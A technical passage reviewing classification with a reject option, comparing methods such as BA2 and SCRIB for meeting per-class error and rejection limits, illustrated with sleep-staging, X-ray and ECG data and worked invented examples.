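Methods of this kind usually choose the rule that rejects the fewest cases while meeting the error limits. *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (2026) does this for two classes, on the grounds that a system that abstains too often is of little use. But minimizing total rejections does little to protect a small class. N1 makes up a tenth of the invented epochs, so rejecting all of it lowers coverage by at most ten percentage points. Doing so still reduces total rejections if it lets the system accept more than 100 additional wake and N2 epochs.

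A user who wants the system to answer N1 can cap N1's rejection rate, loosen the error target or use a better classifier. Only the cap requires the system to answer. The other two options raise the maximum number of N1 epochs it can accept. Raising the limit on N1's class-specific risk from 10% to 30% would raise that maximum from 51 to 65. A classifier that got 80 of the 100 N1 epochs right, instead of 46, could accept up to 88 at a risk of 10%.

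### Capping rejection directly

Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*, cap rejection separately for the positive and negative classes. The user supplies both caps. Their method, BA2, uses a score that is higher for likely positives. It labels cases above an upper threshold positive and those below a lower threshold negative, and rejects the rest.

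1. Draw the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. For every possible threshold, it plots the share of negatives scoring above the threshold ($x$) against the share of positives scoring above it ($y$).
2. Put the lower threshold at the top right end of the curve, $(x_1, y_1) = (1, 1)$, and the upper threshold at the bottom left end, $(x_2, y_2) = (0, 0)$. At this stage the system rejects everything.
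3. Compute the rejection rates, which are $x_1 - x_2$ for negatives and $y_1 - y_2$ for positives.
4. If only the negatives exceed their cap, move the top right point 0.01 to the left. If only the positives do, move the bottom left point 0.01 to the right. If both do, choose the move that keeps the two rates in proportion to their caps.
5. Stop when both rates are within their caps.

Step 4 works because the curve is steep at the bottom left and flat at the top right, so moving from the flat end releases mostly negatives and moving from the steep end releases mostly positives.

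Guan and colleagues compared BA2 with an older method that caps only the overall rejection rate and minimizes the cost of errors. One of the datasets, on abalone, has 335 positives and 3,842 negatives. With an overall cap of 30%, the older method rejected 73% of the positives and 27% of the negatives. With a cap of 30% on each class, BA2 rejected 28% of the positives and 29% of the negatives. Of the positives that each method accepted, the older method labeled 26% correctly and BA2 labeled 83% correctly.

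The caps account for only part of that improvement. The older method weighted both kinds of error equally, which favours the negative label when negatives are eleven times as common. When Guan and colleagues weighted a missed positive twice as heavily as a false alarm, the older method labelled 73% of accepted positives correctly. It still rejected 42% of all positives, so the new weights improved the labels but did not keep rejection of positives under 30%.

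BA2 meets its rejection caps only approximately on new data. On a dataset about contraceptive choice, caps of 20% for positives and 30% for negatives led to rejection rates of 21% and 34%. BA2 also sets no limit on errors. With both caps at 30% on the same dataset, it mislabelled 48% of the positives it accepted. A user who wants N1 to be answered, and answered correctly, needs both a rejection cap and an error limit.

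*Classification with abstention but without disparities* (Schreuder and Chzhen, 2021) fixes rejection rates exactly, but for groups of people instead of classes. The user chooses the share $\alpha_s$ of each group $s$ that the system must answer. The method then minimizes the overall risk, subject to those shares and to the system giving the positive label to the same proportion of answered cases in every group. The best rule rejects scores within a band whose position and width depend on the group.

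The method finds these bands without labelled data, because it can count how many people in a group get an answer, or a positive answer, without knowing their true class. With enough unlabelled cases, it nearly meets both conditions however poor the base classifier is, although a poor classifier still makes more errors.

This method cannot guarantee that the system answers a given share of N1 epochs, because it needs a case's group before it can choose that group's band. A hospital knows a patient's sex or age in advance, but the system has to predict whether an epoch is N1. BA2 avoids this problem by applying the same two thresholds to every case and using labelled data to estimate how many cases of each class they reject. The equal-proportions condition is also doubtful in medicine, where a disease may really be more common in one group.

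*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) combines a minimum acceptance rate with a maximum risk, but sets them for all classes together rather than for each class. It meets both limits by allowing several labels for an accepted case, while keeping the average number of labels as small as possible. In sleep staging, an epoch with several labels goes to a technician, so this method would replace some rejections with accepted epochs that still need manual review.

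### What errors and referrals cost

*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* divides methods that abstain on doubtful cases by what the user supplies: the costs of errors and rejections, a minimum coverage, or a maximum risk. A user who supplies a maximum risk doesn't have to state the costs, but still needs a rough idea of them to choose between a limit of, say, 5% and one of 20%.

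Suppose a patient has a disease with probability $p$. Let $c_m$ be the cost of missing the disease, $c_f$ the cost of a false alarm and $c_r$ the cost of referring the patient to a doctor. The expected cost is $p\,c_m$ for the label "healthy", $(1-p)\,c_f$ for the label "ill", and $c_r$ for a referral. If referral is worth using at all, the cheapest rule is

$$\text{healthy if } p < \frac{c_r}{c_m}, \qquad \text{ill if } p > 1 - \frac{c_r}{c_f}, \qquad \text{refer otherwise}.$$

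*Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) uses a pneumonia example in which a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a referral as 0.5, the system should label patients healthy when their probability of pneumonia is below about 0.5%, label them ill when it is above 50%, and refer everyone in between. If a referral counts as more than 0.99, the system should never refer, because labelling patients ill above a probability of 1% and healthy below it gives a lower expected loss.

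If the probabilities are right, these cutoffs limit the predicted-class error. Each patient labelled healthy has at most a 0.5% chance of pneumonia, so the error among those labels is at most 0.5%. The cutoffs alone do not determine the class-specific risk, which also depends on how many ill patients have low scores. To estimate it, the user can apply the cutoffs to the validation set, calculate the error rate in each true class, and use these rates as first drafts of the targets.

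An experiment on chest X-rays supports putting the costs into the thresholds and leaving the base classifier's training alone. Autor and colleagues trained one network with a 99-to-1 weight on pneumonia and another without weights, then adjusted the second network's predictions for the costs. The unweighted network did better on the weighted costs in every run. The researchers' explanation is that heavy weighting pushes all predictions towards pneumonia, after which telling the patients apart more accurately does little to reduce the training loss.

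Costs can also justify different levels of strictness for different classes. Raising the invented system's threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 has these effects:

| Class | Extra epochs for the technician | Errors avoided | Extra epochs per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wake | 45 | 5 | 9.0 |
| N2 | 80 | 12 | 6.7 |
| N1 | 25 | 15 | 1.7 |

A user willing to have a technician check up to five epochs to avoid one error would want the stricter threshold for N1 but not for wake or N2. This assumes that the technician makes no errors and that an error matters equally in every stage. If confusing wake with sleep is especially harmful, checking nine extra epochs to avoid one error may be worthwhile.

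### What the classifier and the reviewers allow

A target also has to suit the classifier. Loosening the target where the network is weaker, as Lin and colleagues did for heart recordings, is a sensible way to compare methods. In a clinic, though, it would mean accepting more wrong diagnoses only because the network is weaker.

Rejection rises steeply as targets tighten. Rava and Gang simulated two equally common classes whose measurements follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. When the centres are two units apart, even the best classifier mislabels 15.9% of each class if it never abstains. The table gives the lowest rejection rate that meets each target for class-specific risk. The result for the 10% target is theirs, and the others follow from the same formulas.

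| Target for class 1 | Target for class 2 | Class 1 rejected | Class 2 rejected | All rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 10% | 10% | 19% | 19% | 19% |
| 5% | 5% | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 1% | 1% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| 5% | 20% | 12% | 23% | 18% |

These rates assume perfect knowledge of the two curves. When Rava and Gang chose thresholds from 500 labelled cases per class and required 95% confidence in meeting both 10% targets, average rejection rose from 19% to 42%. With the centres three units apart, the best classifier meets both targets without rejecting anything, and their procedure rejected 1.7% of cases. Separating the classes better therefore saves far more work than adjusting the thresholds in any way.

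The last row shows that loosening a class's error target may not help that class as the user hopes. Compared with a 5% target for both classes, a 20% target for class 2 cuts that class's rejection rate from 43% to 23%. For every 100 class 2 cases, the system therefore answers 20 more, but it gets about 12 of them wrong and 8 right. Class 1 benefits most. Its rejection rate falls from 43% to 12% because the system can now assign the label "class 1" much more freely.

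The reviewers' capacity sets another bound. If they can examine a share $B$ of all cases, the rejection rates have to satisfy

$$\sum_k \pi_k\, \rho_k \leq B,$$

where $\pi_k$ is again the share of class $k$. For the invented sleep data, the accuracy of the network gives the smallest possible workload. With a 10% target for every stage, it would have to reject at least 49 N1 and 3 N2 epochs in every 1,000. With 5%, it would have to reject at least 52 N1 and 18 N2 epochs. A technician who can check 60 epochs per 1,000 therefore cannot support the 5% targets.

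Passing this test does not guarantee a manageable workload, because the test assumes that every wrong label scores below every right one. In the bell-curve example with 10% targets, the same calculation gives a minimum rejection rate of 6.5%, about a third of the true minimum of 19%.

Schreuder and Chzhen also base rejection rates on the number of experts available to review rejected cases, and they warn that their approach assumes these reviewers judge the cases accurately and fairly. If the reviewers are overworked, or disagree as much as sleep experts do about N1, the user should include reviewers' errors in $c_r$ as well as their time. The higher $c_r$ makes heavy rejection of N1 less attractive.

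### Equal or unequal targets

Equal targets are easy to explain and check, and they suit a user who has no reason to think errors in one class are worse than errors in another. They also stop a user from loosening the target for a hard class whenever it becomes inconvenient. But equal error targets can lead to very different rejection rates. With a 10% error target for every sleep stage, the system may answer all wake epochs but has to reject about half of N1 epochs.

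Unequal targets make sense when errors in different classes have different consequences. *HNPclassifier* (2026) describes software for classes that the user ranks by importance, such as severe disease, mild disease and healthy. The software limits only errors that place a case in a less important class, such as calling a severe case mild. The user sets a separate limit for each class, and the software keeps the remaining errors as low as it can. Its classifier always gives a label, but treating errors towards less important classes differently is also useful for classifiers that can abstain.

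A good way to choose unequal targets is to write down the highest tolerable error for each class before looking at the network's results. If the network can't meet the N1 target without rejecting nearly all N1 examples, the user knows it isn't ready to label N1. A user who started from the results would have set a looser target, and the same network would have appeared to succeed.

When there are many classes, Lin and colleagues recommend that the user choose targets by hand only for those that are especially important, hard or easy, and let the rest share a threshold. Zhao and Su (2023) prove in *Controlling FSR in Selective Classification* that, when the scores are true probabilities, the single cutoff of Chow's rule gives the most correct labels for a given overall risk (which corresponds to the false selection rate, or FSR). Any class limit that changes the rule therefore gives up some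 correct labels, so the user should be able to say what the limit protects.

### Testing whether the targets can be met together

If the system has to answer every case, some sets of class limits are impossible, and Tian and Feng (2021) give a test in *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning*. Let $R_k(h)$ be the share of class $k$ that a classifier $h$ mislabels, and $a_k$ the limit on it. Choose weights $w_k$ that sum to one, so that the weighted error $\sum_k w_k R_k(h)$ cannot exceed 1. Then, for any penalties $\lambda_k \geq 0$, compute

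$$G(\lambda) = \min_h \sum_k (w_k + \lambda_k) R_k(h) - \sum_k \lambda_k a_k.$$

If a classifier meets every limit, $\lambda_k (R_k(h) - a_k)$ is never positive, so $G(\lambda)$ cannot exceed that classifier's weighted error, which is at most 1. So if any choice of penalties makes $G(\lambda)$ greater than 1, no classifier can meet all the limits. The minimum is easy to find, because the best classifier for given penalties picks the class with the largest value of $(w_k + \lambda_k)\,P(Y = k \mid x)/\pi_k$.

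In the bell-curve example, the two error rates cannot add up to less than 0.317. With limits of 10%, weights of one half and the same penalty $\lambda$ for both classes,

$$G(\lambda) = 0.317\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \lambda\right) - 0.2\lambda = 0.159 + 0.117\lambda.$$

This exceeds 1 when $\lambda$ is above about 7.2, so the limits cannot be met without rejection. Limits of 20% can be met without it, because a cutoff halfway between the curves mislabels 15.9% of each class.

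With real data, the user has to replace the true probabilities with the network's estimates, so the result is only as good as those estimates. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) also warns that some combinations of limits are infeasible. It addresses the case where some training labels are wrong, which is likely for N1.

Rejection changes the test. Limits on class-specific risk alone are always possible, because the system can reject everything, so the user has to test them together with caps on rejection. For two classes, the ROC curve that BA2 uses is enough. Any two points on it, with $x_1 \geq x_2$, give the rejection rates in step 3 above, and also the class-specific risks:

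$$r_{\text{neg}} = \frac{x_2}{1 - x_1 + x_2}, \qquad r_{\text{pos}} = \frac{1 - y_1}{1 - y_1 + y_2}.$$

Suppose the curve passes through (0.30, 0.95) and (0.05, 0.60). Placing the thresholds at these points rejects 25% of negatives and 35% of positives, with risks of 6.7% and 7.7%. These thresholds meet a 10% limit on each risk but exceed a 30% limit on rejected positives. A curve with 100 points has 4,950 pairs, so a computer can try them all. If no pair meets all four limits, on risk and rejection for each class, then two thresholds on this score cannot meet them on these data.

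With more classes there are too many combinations of thresholds to try, but the earlier limit on accuracy among accepted cases, $p/c$, rules out many sets of targets in advance. For class $k$, with accuracy $p_k$ before rejection, risk target $r_k^*$ and rejection cap $\rho_k^*$, it becomes

$$(1 - r_k^*)(1 - \rho_k^*) \leq p_k.$$

This holds for any rule that keeps the base classifier's top label when it accepts a case. A set classifier can sometimes do better for one class by excluding the top label and keeping another, though this tends to cause errors in the excluded class.

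For N1, a risk target of 10% and a rejection cap of 30% would require the network to label 63 of every 100 epochs correctly, but it labels only 46 correctly. The user can raise the risk target to at least 35%, raise the rejection cap to at least 49%, or find a network that labels 63 correctly.

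## Searching for a separate threshold for each class

When every class has a risk target, the user has to find thresholds that meet all the targets. A single threshold on the top score was not enough for the invented sleep data, where each stricter setting raised the risk for N1. H. C. Yau and M. T. Manry gave each class its own threshold in 1992 to even out error and rejection rates across classes, and later researchers did so for several other purposes.

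### Cutoffs on the predicted label

In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) aimed for higher overall accuracy. Like Chow's rule, their rule picks the class $i$ with the highest score, but it accepts the label only if the score reaches that class's own cutoff, $m_i(x) \geq T_i$.

Separate cutoffs can help because Chow's rule is optimal only when the probabilities are correct, and a classifier's estimates tend to be worst where classes overlap. Suppose a network scores one epoch 0.75 for wake when the true probability is 0.60, and another 0.60 for N1 when the true probability is 0.75. With the true probabilities and a cutoff of 0.7, Chow's rule would reject the first epoch and accept the second. No single cutoff on the network's scores can do this, since any cutoff low enough to accept 0.60 also accepts 0.75. Cutoffs of 0.8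 for wake and 0.55 for N1 reject the first epoch and accept the second.

To find the cutoffs, Fumera and colleagues start with values so low that the classifier rejects nothing. At each step they try raising each cutoff by various amounts, and keep the change that gains the most accuracy per extra rejection. They stop when no change improves accuracy without exceeding a cap on total rejections.

Fumera and colleagues tested the rule on remote-sensing images of English farmland, where each pixel showed one of five kinds of ground cover. Separate cutoffs gave higher accuracy than a single one at rejection rates up to 20%. But they chose the cutoffs on the same test data that they used to measure accuracy. Five equal cutoffs are the same as a single one, so the best five can never do worse than the best single cutoff on the data used to choose them. Some of the measured gain may therefore disappear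 on new data.

In *Classification with reject option in gene expression data*, Hanczar and Dougherty (2008) set an error limit for each of two classes, such as two types of cancer. Their classifier outputs a number that is low for class 1 and high for class 2, and rejects cases that fall between two cutoffs. The search starts with the cutoffs as far apart as possible. It lowers the upper cutoff as far as the limit for class 1 allows, then raises the lower cutoff as far as the limit for class 2 allows, and repeats both steps until neither cutoff can move.

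The search needs several rounds because this method counts each class's errors as a share of all accepted cases. Accepting more cases at one end increases that total, which allows more errors at the other. Dividing by all accepted cases also makes the limit weaker than a limit on class-specific risk. In the invented sleep data, at a threshold of 0.7, the 19 mislabelled N1 epochs are only 2.2% of the 875 accepted epochs. N1 would pass a 5% limit of this kind even though its class-specific risk is 63%.

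In a simulation based on colon cancer data, the classifier was wrong about 15% of the time without rejection. With a target error rate of 5%, it rejected 91% of cases. With a 15% target, it should not have needed to reject any, but it rejected 12% because Hanczar and Dougherty had set aside half of the training data for choosing cutoffs, which weakened the classifier. In another simulation, the search found no solution with 50 training cases. On real data from 62 people, with a 10% target, the method rejected more than 90% of cases, but the error rate still ranged from 14% to 53%.

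Hanczar and Dougherty credit M. Li and I. Sethi (2006) with the goal of rejecting as few cases as possible while keeping each class's error rate within a given limit. Others extended this approach to more than two classes. Jrad, Grall-Maës and Beauseroy (2009), in *Gaussian Mixture Models for multiclass problems with performance constraints*, allow the output to be a subset of the classes. They model each class as a sum of bell curves and derive the decision rule from these models. *Optimal Decision Rule with Class-Selective Rejection and Performance Constraints* gives the general form of the problem, in which the user supplies a loss to minimize, the subsets the rule may output and the limits it must meet. Lin and colleagues present SCRIB as the first method to control class-specific risk with more than two classes. Because of this earlier work, that claim is safer if limited to methods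 that take an existing classifier's scores as given.

Security researchers also adopted separate thresholds. Malicious software changes over time, so a classifier trained on old examples becomes less reliable. *Transcend* (Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues, 2017) detects this by comparing new programs with those used in training. *Transcending TRANSCEND* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) states the decision rule formally. After the classifier predicts a class, the method computes the prediction's credibility, which is the share of known examples of that class that fit the class no better than the new program does. The method rejects the prediction if its credibility is below the threshold for the predicted class.

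The original Transcend search tried every combination of thresholds on a grid. With 100 possible values per class, that means 10,000 combinations for two classes and 10 billion for five. Barbero and colleagues replaced it with a search over random combinations.

Cutoffs on the predicted label are an awkward way to lower the class-specific risk of N1. A mislabelled N1 epoch has another label, such as wake or N2, so raising the N1 cutoff does not remove the error. It only rejects epochs labelled N1, including the correct ones, which increases N1's class-specific risk. The user would have to raise the cutoffs for wake and N2 instead, which would reject doubtful epochs with those labels whether or not N1 was a likely alternative.

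### How SCRIB decides

SCRIB is a set classifier of the kind described earlier: it outputs every label whose score reaches that class's threshold $t_k$, and accepts the case if there is exactly one. Here are five epochs with thresholds of 0.40 for wake, 0.30 for N2 and 0.25 for N1:

| Wake score | N2 score | N1 score | SCRIB's set | SCRIB's decision | Single cutoff of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
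| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.45 | {N1} | label N1 | reject |
| 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.35 | {wake, N1} | reject | reject |
| 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.26 | {wake, N1} | reject | label wake |
| 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.02 | {wake} | label wake | label wake |
| 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.24 | {N2} | label N2 | reject |

SCRIB labels the first epoch N1, despite a score of only 0.45, because neither of the other classes reaches its threshold. The third and fourth epochs have the same top score, but SCRIB rejects only the one where N1 is the likely alternative. A low N1 threshold reduces N1's class-specific risk because it stops the system from labelling a true N1 epoch as wake whenever the N1 score is at least 0.25. However, the system also rejects true wake epochs with N1 scores that high.

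In the fifth epoch, wake has the highest score but is just below its threshold, so SCRIB outputs N2. Separate thresholds can therefore change which label the system gives, as well as whether it gives one.

The three thresholds add up to 0.95. Whenever the thresholds add up to at most 1, the set cannot be empty. If it were, every score would be below its threshold, and since the scores sum to one,

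$$1 = \sum_k m_k(x) < \sum_k t_k \leq 1,$$

which is impossible.

SCRIB's search does not keep the sum below 1, so it matters that the code counts empty sets as rejections. The definition in Lin and colleagues' paper counts only sets with more than one label. Under that definition, the search could set the thresholds so high that nearly every set was empty, with almost no rejections and almost no errors.

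PyHealth, a software library that includes SCRIB, has an option to fill an empty prediction set with the top-scoring class. This turns some rejections into labels and can add errors, so the user should decide whether to use it before searching for thresholds.

### The loss and the search

SCRIB combines the rejection rate and the risk targets in one number, the loss, which it computes on the validation set:

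$$\hat{L}(t) = \hat{A}(t) + \sum_k \lambda_k \left(\max\{0,\ \hat{r}_k(t) - r_k^*\}\right)^2.$$

Here $\hat{A}$ is the share of cases rejected, $\hat{r}_k$ is the observed risk of class $k$, and $r_k^*$ is its target. A class at or below its target adds nothing. $\hat{A}$ can also be the average number of labels, but Lin and colleagues used the rejection rate in their experiments.

Every penalty weight $\lambda_k$ is 10,000, so a class that exceeds its target by one percentage point adds $10{,}000 \times 0.01^2 = 1$ to the loss, as much as rejecting every case. In effect, the search is for thresholds that reject the fewest cases while meeting the targets.

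The output changes only when a threshold crosses the score of some case, so the search only has to try scores that occur in the validation set. It runs as follows:

1. For each class, pick a starting threshold at random from that class's scores.
2. For each class in turn, keep the other thresholds fixed and find the value that gives the lowest loss.
3. Of these possible changes, make only the one that lowers the loss most.
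4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no single change lowers the loss.
5. Try 1,000 random combinations of nearby thresholds, in case changing several at once does better.
6. Run the search from ten random starts and keep the thresholds with the lowest loss.

Most of the computation is in step 2, which Lin and colleagues speed up with a routine called QuickSearch. Instead of computing each loss from scratch, QuickSearch keeps running counts. It tracks how many labels are in each case's set, how many cases of each true class the system accepts, and how many of those it mislabels. When the N1 threshold rises past a case's N1 score, N1 drops out of that case's set, and no other set changes. If the set had two labels, the system now accepts the case. If N1 was the only label, the set is now empty and the system rejects the case.

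This example has five epochs, with the wake threshold at 0.40 and the N2 threshold at 0.30. At the start, every set includes N1.

| N1 threshold | Epoch that changes (wake, N2, N1 scores) | True stage | New output | Rejected | Wrong among accepted N1 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | – | – | – | 4 of 5 | 0 of 1 |
| 0.20 | 0.85, 0.05, 0.10 | wake | {wake} | 3 of 5 | 0 of 1 |
| 0.28 | 0.10, 0.70, 0.20 | N2 | {N2} | 2 of 5 | 0 of 1 |
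| 0.35 | 0.15, 0.57, 0.28 | N1 | {N2} | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |
| 0.45 | 0.45, 0.20, 0.35 | wake | {wake} | 0 of 5 | 1 of 2 |

With a 10% target for every stage, the loss at a threshold of 0.28 is just the rejection rate, 0.4. At 0.45 the system rejects nothing, but N1 exceeds its target by 40 points, which adds 1,600 to the loss. QuickSearch therefore selects 0.28.

If the threshold went above 0.45, the remaining N1 epoch would have an empty set, and the system would reject it. Raising a SCRIB threshold can therefore reduce rejections at first and then increase them, so SCRIB has to search each threshold's whole range. In the method of Fumera and colleagues, a higher cutoff can never reduce rejections, so their search only has to move upwards.

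For $K$ classes and $N$ validation cases, QuickSearch needs about $KN$ operations per threshold search, whereas computing each loss from scratch would take about $KN^2$. Half of the held-out ISRUC data is 11,240 epochs, so with five stages QuickSearch reduces the number of operations from about 630 million to 56,000.

Lin and colleagues compared SCRIB's search with several general-purpose optimization methods, running each 40 times. On ISRUC, SCRIB's search averaged a loss of 0.73. The next best, Powell's method, averaged 3.1, and Bayesian optimization averaged 544. Two methods that follow the slope of the loss averaged 1,356, probably because the loss is flat between scores and jumps at them, so its slope doesn't show which way to move the thresholds. SCRIB's search took about 10 seconds on ISRUC and 35 on Sleep-EDF. Without the random combinations in step 5, its average loss on ISRUC rose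 to 2.0, which suggests that changing one threshold at a time can get stuck.

### Lower class risks and more rejections

Lin and colleagues tested SCRIB on the four medical datasets described earlier, with a target of 15% for each class in ECG and 10% for each class in the others. They compared it with SGR, a method called LABEL, and a version of SCRIB that used the same threshold for every class. LABEL used the same target as a limit on each class's miss rate. The SGR figures below are repeated from earlier. Each cell gives the average excess over the target in percentage points, followed by the share of cases rejected.

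| Dataset | SGR | LABEL | SCRIB, one shared threshold | SCRIB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray | 5.67 / 56% | 6.43 / 38% | 13.69 / 78% | 3.71 / 64% |
| ISRUC | 8.60 / 43% | 4.23 / 42% | 8.79 / 30% | 1.78 / 71% |
| Sleep-EDF | 16.90 / 1% | 7.21 / 20% | 16.32 / 3% | 0.89 / 34% |
| ECG | 46.23 / 97% | 21.58 / 66% | 7.71 / 57% | 0.90 / 80% |

SCRIB had the lowest excess on all four datasets, beating the best alternative on each by 35% on X-ray, 58% on ISRUC and 88% on the other two. The difference on X-ray could be due to chance ($p = 0.34$), but the other three are statistically significant. The same loss with one shared threshold led to a much higher excess on every dataset, so the improvement depends on having separate thresholds.

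The search probably accounts for little of SCRIB's remaining excess. In the comparison of optimization methods, its average loss was 0.35 on Sleep-EDF and 0.78 on ECG, close to the rejection rates of 34% and 80%. The penalties were therefore almost zero, so the thresholds met the targets on the validation data. The excess on the test data must come mostly from differences between the validation and test halves. This would also explain why the excess is largest on X-ray, where each half contains only about 17 COVID-19 images.

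SCRIB achieves lower risks than SGR but rejects more epochs. Of the roughly 890 epochs in an ISRUC night, SGR leaves about 380 to a technician and SCRIB leaves about 630. On Sleep-EDF, SGR rejects 1% of epochs and SCRIB rejects 34%. SCRIB's target is stricter, since a 10% limit on every stage is much harder to meet than a 10% limit on the average.

ECG is an exception, because SCRIB had a much lower excess than SGR there and also rejected fewer cases, 80% instead of 97%.

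Reducing the risk for one class can also raise the overall risk. In the stricter run on the sleep data, where SGR had a 5% overall target, Lin and colleagues gave SCRIB a separate target for each sleep stage. On ISRUC, SCRIB had a much lower risk than SGR for N1 but a higher overall risk (7.6% versus 4.8%). On Sleep-EDF, the two methods had almost the same overall risk.

A low excess does not mean that SCRIB answers the hard classes, and Lin and colleagues do not report rejection rates by class for SCRIB either. Sleep stages other than wake make up only 32% of the held-out Sleep-EDF epochs, so a system that rejected 34% of the data could in principle have rejected all of them. The risks that Lin and colleagues plot suggest that SCRIB accepted some epochs from each stage, but do not show how many. Their code includes the network's ISRUC predictions, so anyone can compute these rejection rates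 for that dataset.

### Separate thresholds and the overall risk

SCRIB can also control overall risk if a single penalty on that risk replaces the penalties for each class. Lin and colleagues used this version to check the search and to test whether separate thresholds help when the user has only one target. They plotted accuracy on accepted cases against the rejection rate and computed the area under the curve as a percentage. A larger area means higher accuracy at a given rejection rate.

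| Data | SGR | SCRIB |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 90.12 | 89.89 |
| X-ray | 89.39 | 89.32 |
| ISRUC | 87.55 | 90.77 |
| Sleep-EDF | 96.50 | 96.62 |
| ECG | 77.03 | 82.55 |

Lin and colleagues generated the probabilities for the synthetic data and drew the labels from them, so the scores are exactly right and a single threshold is the best choice. SCRIB lost only 0.23 points by searching for five thresholds instead of one. The 10,000 validation cases were enough to keep the thresholds from fitting chance patterns.

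Separate thresholds gained 3.2 points on ISRUC and 5.5 on ECG, but the differences on X-ray and Sleep-EDF are small compared with the variation between splits. Lin and colleagues suggest that separate thresholds can do better when a classifier's scores are biased for some classes, as Fumera and colleagues also argue. Lin and colleagues' evidence is stronger than the farmland results because they chose the thresholds on validation data and measured accuracy on test data. For ISRUC and ECG, they also kept each patient's data on one side of the split.

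The ECG network's training is a likely source of bias. To compensate for rare classes, Lin and colleagues repeated the atrial fibrillation recordings ten times during training and the noisy recordings twenty times. A network trained this way tends to overestimate how common these classes are, and separate thresholds can partly correct for this.

However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of separate thresholds. To decide whether to reject, SGR uses only the highest score, while SCRIB also uses the scores of the other classes, so some of the gain may come from this extra information. A fairer test would include SCRIB with one shared threshold, as in the experiment on class-specific risks.

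### Why SCRIB can give up a rare class

SCRIB's loss limits each class's errors but counts rejections for all classes together. The rejection rate in the loss is an average weighted by class size:

$$\hat{A} = \sum_k \pi_k\, \rho_k.$$

Rejecting every example of a class that makes up 1% of the data therefore adds 0.01 to the loss. With a penalty weight of 10,000, exceeding that class's risk target by 0.1 percentage points also adds 0.01. If the excess is any larger, rejecting the whole class adds less to the loss than missing the target does.

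More generally, if the system could reject class $k$ without affecting other classes, doing so would lower the loss whenever the class exceeded its target by more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi_k}{\lambda_k}}.$$

This is 0.15 percentage points for N3 in Sleep-EDF, which makes up 2.3% of the held-out epochs, and 0.36 points for N1 in ISRUC, which makes up 12.7%. In practice the saving is smaller, because thresholds that reject one class also reject similar-looking cases from others. Giving up a rare class that resembles a common one therefore means rejecting more cases than the formula suggests.

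In the X-ray data, one or two errors can put a small class over its risk target. Suppose the validation half contains 17 COVID-19 images and the system accepts all of them. With one error, the risk is 5.9%, below the 10% target. With two, it is 11.8%, and the penalty is 3.1, about three times the loss from rejecting every image in the dataset. If the system accepts fewer than ten COVID-19 images, a single error exceeds the target. The search therefore strongly favors rejecting COVID-19 images until no errors remain, because this avoids a large penalty, and rejecting correctly classified images along the way adds very little to the loss.

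Raising the penalty weight for an important rare class makes this worse. If $\lambda_k$ goes from 10,000 to 1,000,000, giving up a class that is 1% of the data improves the objective once the class's error rate exceeds its target by 0.01 percentage points instead of 0.1. Lowering the weight to 100 raises that margin to one percentage point, but only because errors in the class are penalized less.

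Minimizing total rejections does little to protect a small class from being rejected, even when every class meets its target. In Sleep-EDF, wake is about 30 times as common as N3, so accepting another 1% of wake epochs offsets rejecting almost another 30% of N3 epochs.

Lin and colleagues did not test how often this happens with SCRIB, but Pugnana and Ruggieri (2023) report that traditional rejection methods reject cases from minority classes more often. They suggest that this is why existing methods failed to improve the ranking of cases in their imbalanced data.

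### Weighting rejections by class

The simplest repair is to give each class's rejection rate a weight of its own and replace $\hat{A}$ with

$$\hat{A}_w = \sum_k w_k\, \rho_k, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1.$$

With equal weights, this is the plain average of the class rejection rates. Suppose the search has found two settings for the invented sleep data, both of which meet every risk target:

| | Wake rejected | N2 rejected | N1 rejected | All epochs rejected | Average of class rates |
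|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A | 30 of 600 | 60 of 300 | 95 of 100 | 18.5% | 40.0% |
| Setting B | 60 of 600 | 90 of 300 | 55 of 100 | 20.5% | 31.7% |

The original loss is lower for setting A, where the classifier answers only five N1 epochs. With equal weights, the loss is lower for setting B, where the classifier answers 45. With B, a technician would have to label 20 more epochs in every 1,000, but far fewer N1 epochs.

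The new weights help SCRIB choose between settings that meet the targets, but they do little for a class that misses its target. With five classes and equal weights, rejecting a whole class costs 0.2. At a penalty weight of 10,000, SCRIB would still give up the class rather than exceed its target by more than 0.45 points. To prevent this, the user can add a cap $\rho_k^*$ on each class's rejection rate, with its own penalty:

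$$\hat{L}_{\text{cap}}(t) = \hat{A}_w + \sum_k \lambda_k \left(\max\{0,\ \hat{r}_k - r_k^*\}\right)^2 + \sum_k \mu_k \left(\max\{0,\ \hat{\rho}_k - \rho_k^*\}\right)^2.$$

If the cap for N1 is 60%, setting A exceeds it by 35 points. With $\mu_k$ also at 10,000, this adds 1,225 to the loss, so the search will look for another setting. The change requires little extra computation because QuickSearch already counts the accepted cases of each class. The general formulation of Barbero and colleagues also allows limits on the number of rejections per class.

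When the search penalizes both errors and rejections, it returns thresholds whether or not both limits can be met, so the user has to compare the resulting rates with the limits. For N1 in the invented data, the earlier accuracy check ruled out combining a risk target of 10% with a rejection cap of 30%. With equal penalty weights, the search would tend to exceed both. Even if the scores ranked every correct label above every wrong one, the risk would be about 19% and the rejection rate about 43%.

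Equal weights can also favor rare classes too much. In Sleep-EDF, one rejected N3 epoch would count as much as about 30 rejected wake epochs, so the search might send 29 extra wake epochs to a technician to avoid sending one N3 epoch. A user who would not accept that exchange should choose weights between equal ones and the original class shares, based on how important it is for the system to answer on each class.

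Large weights on small classes also make the thresholds depend more on chance. The validation half has 17 COVID-19 images, so rejecting one more changes the class's rejection rate by almost six percentage points. If the weight on that rate is large, a single unusual image can determine where the search sets a threshold.

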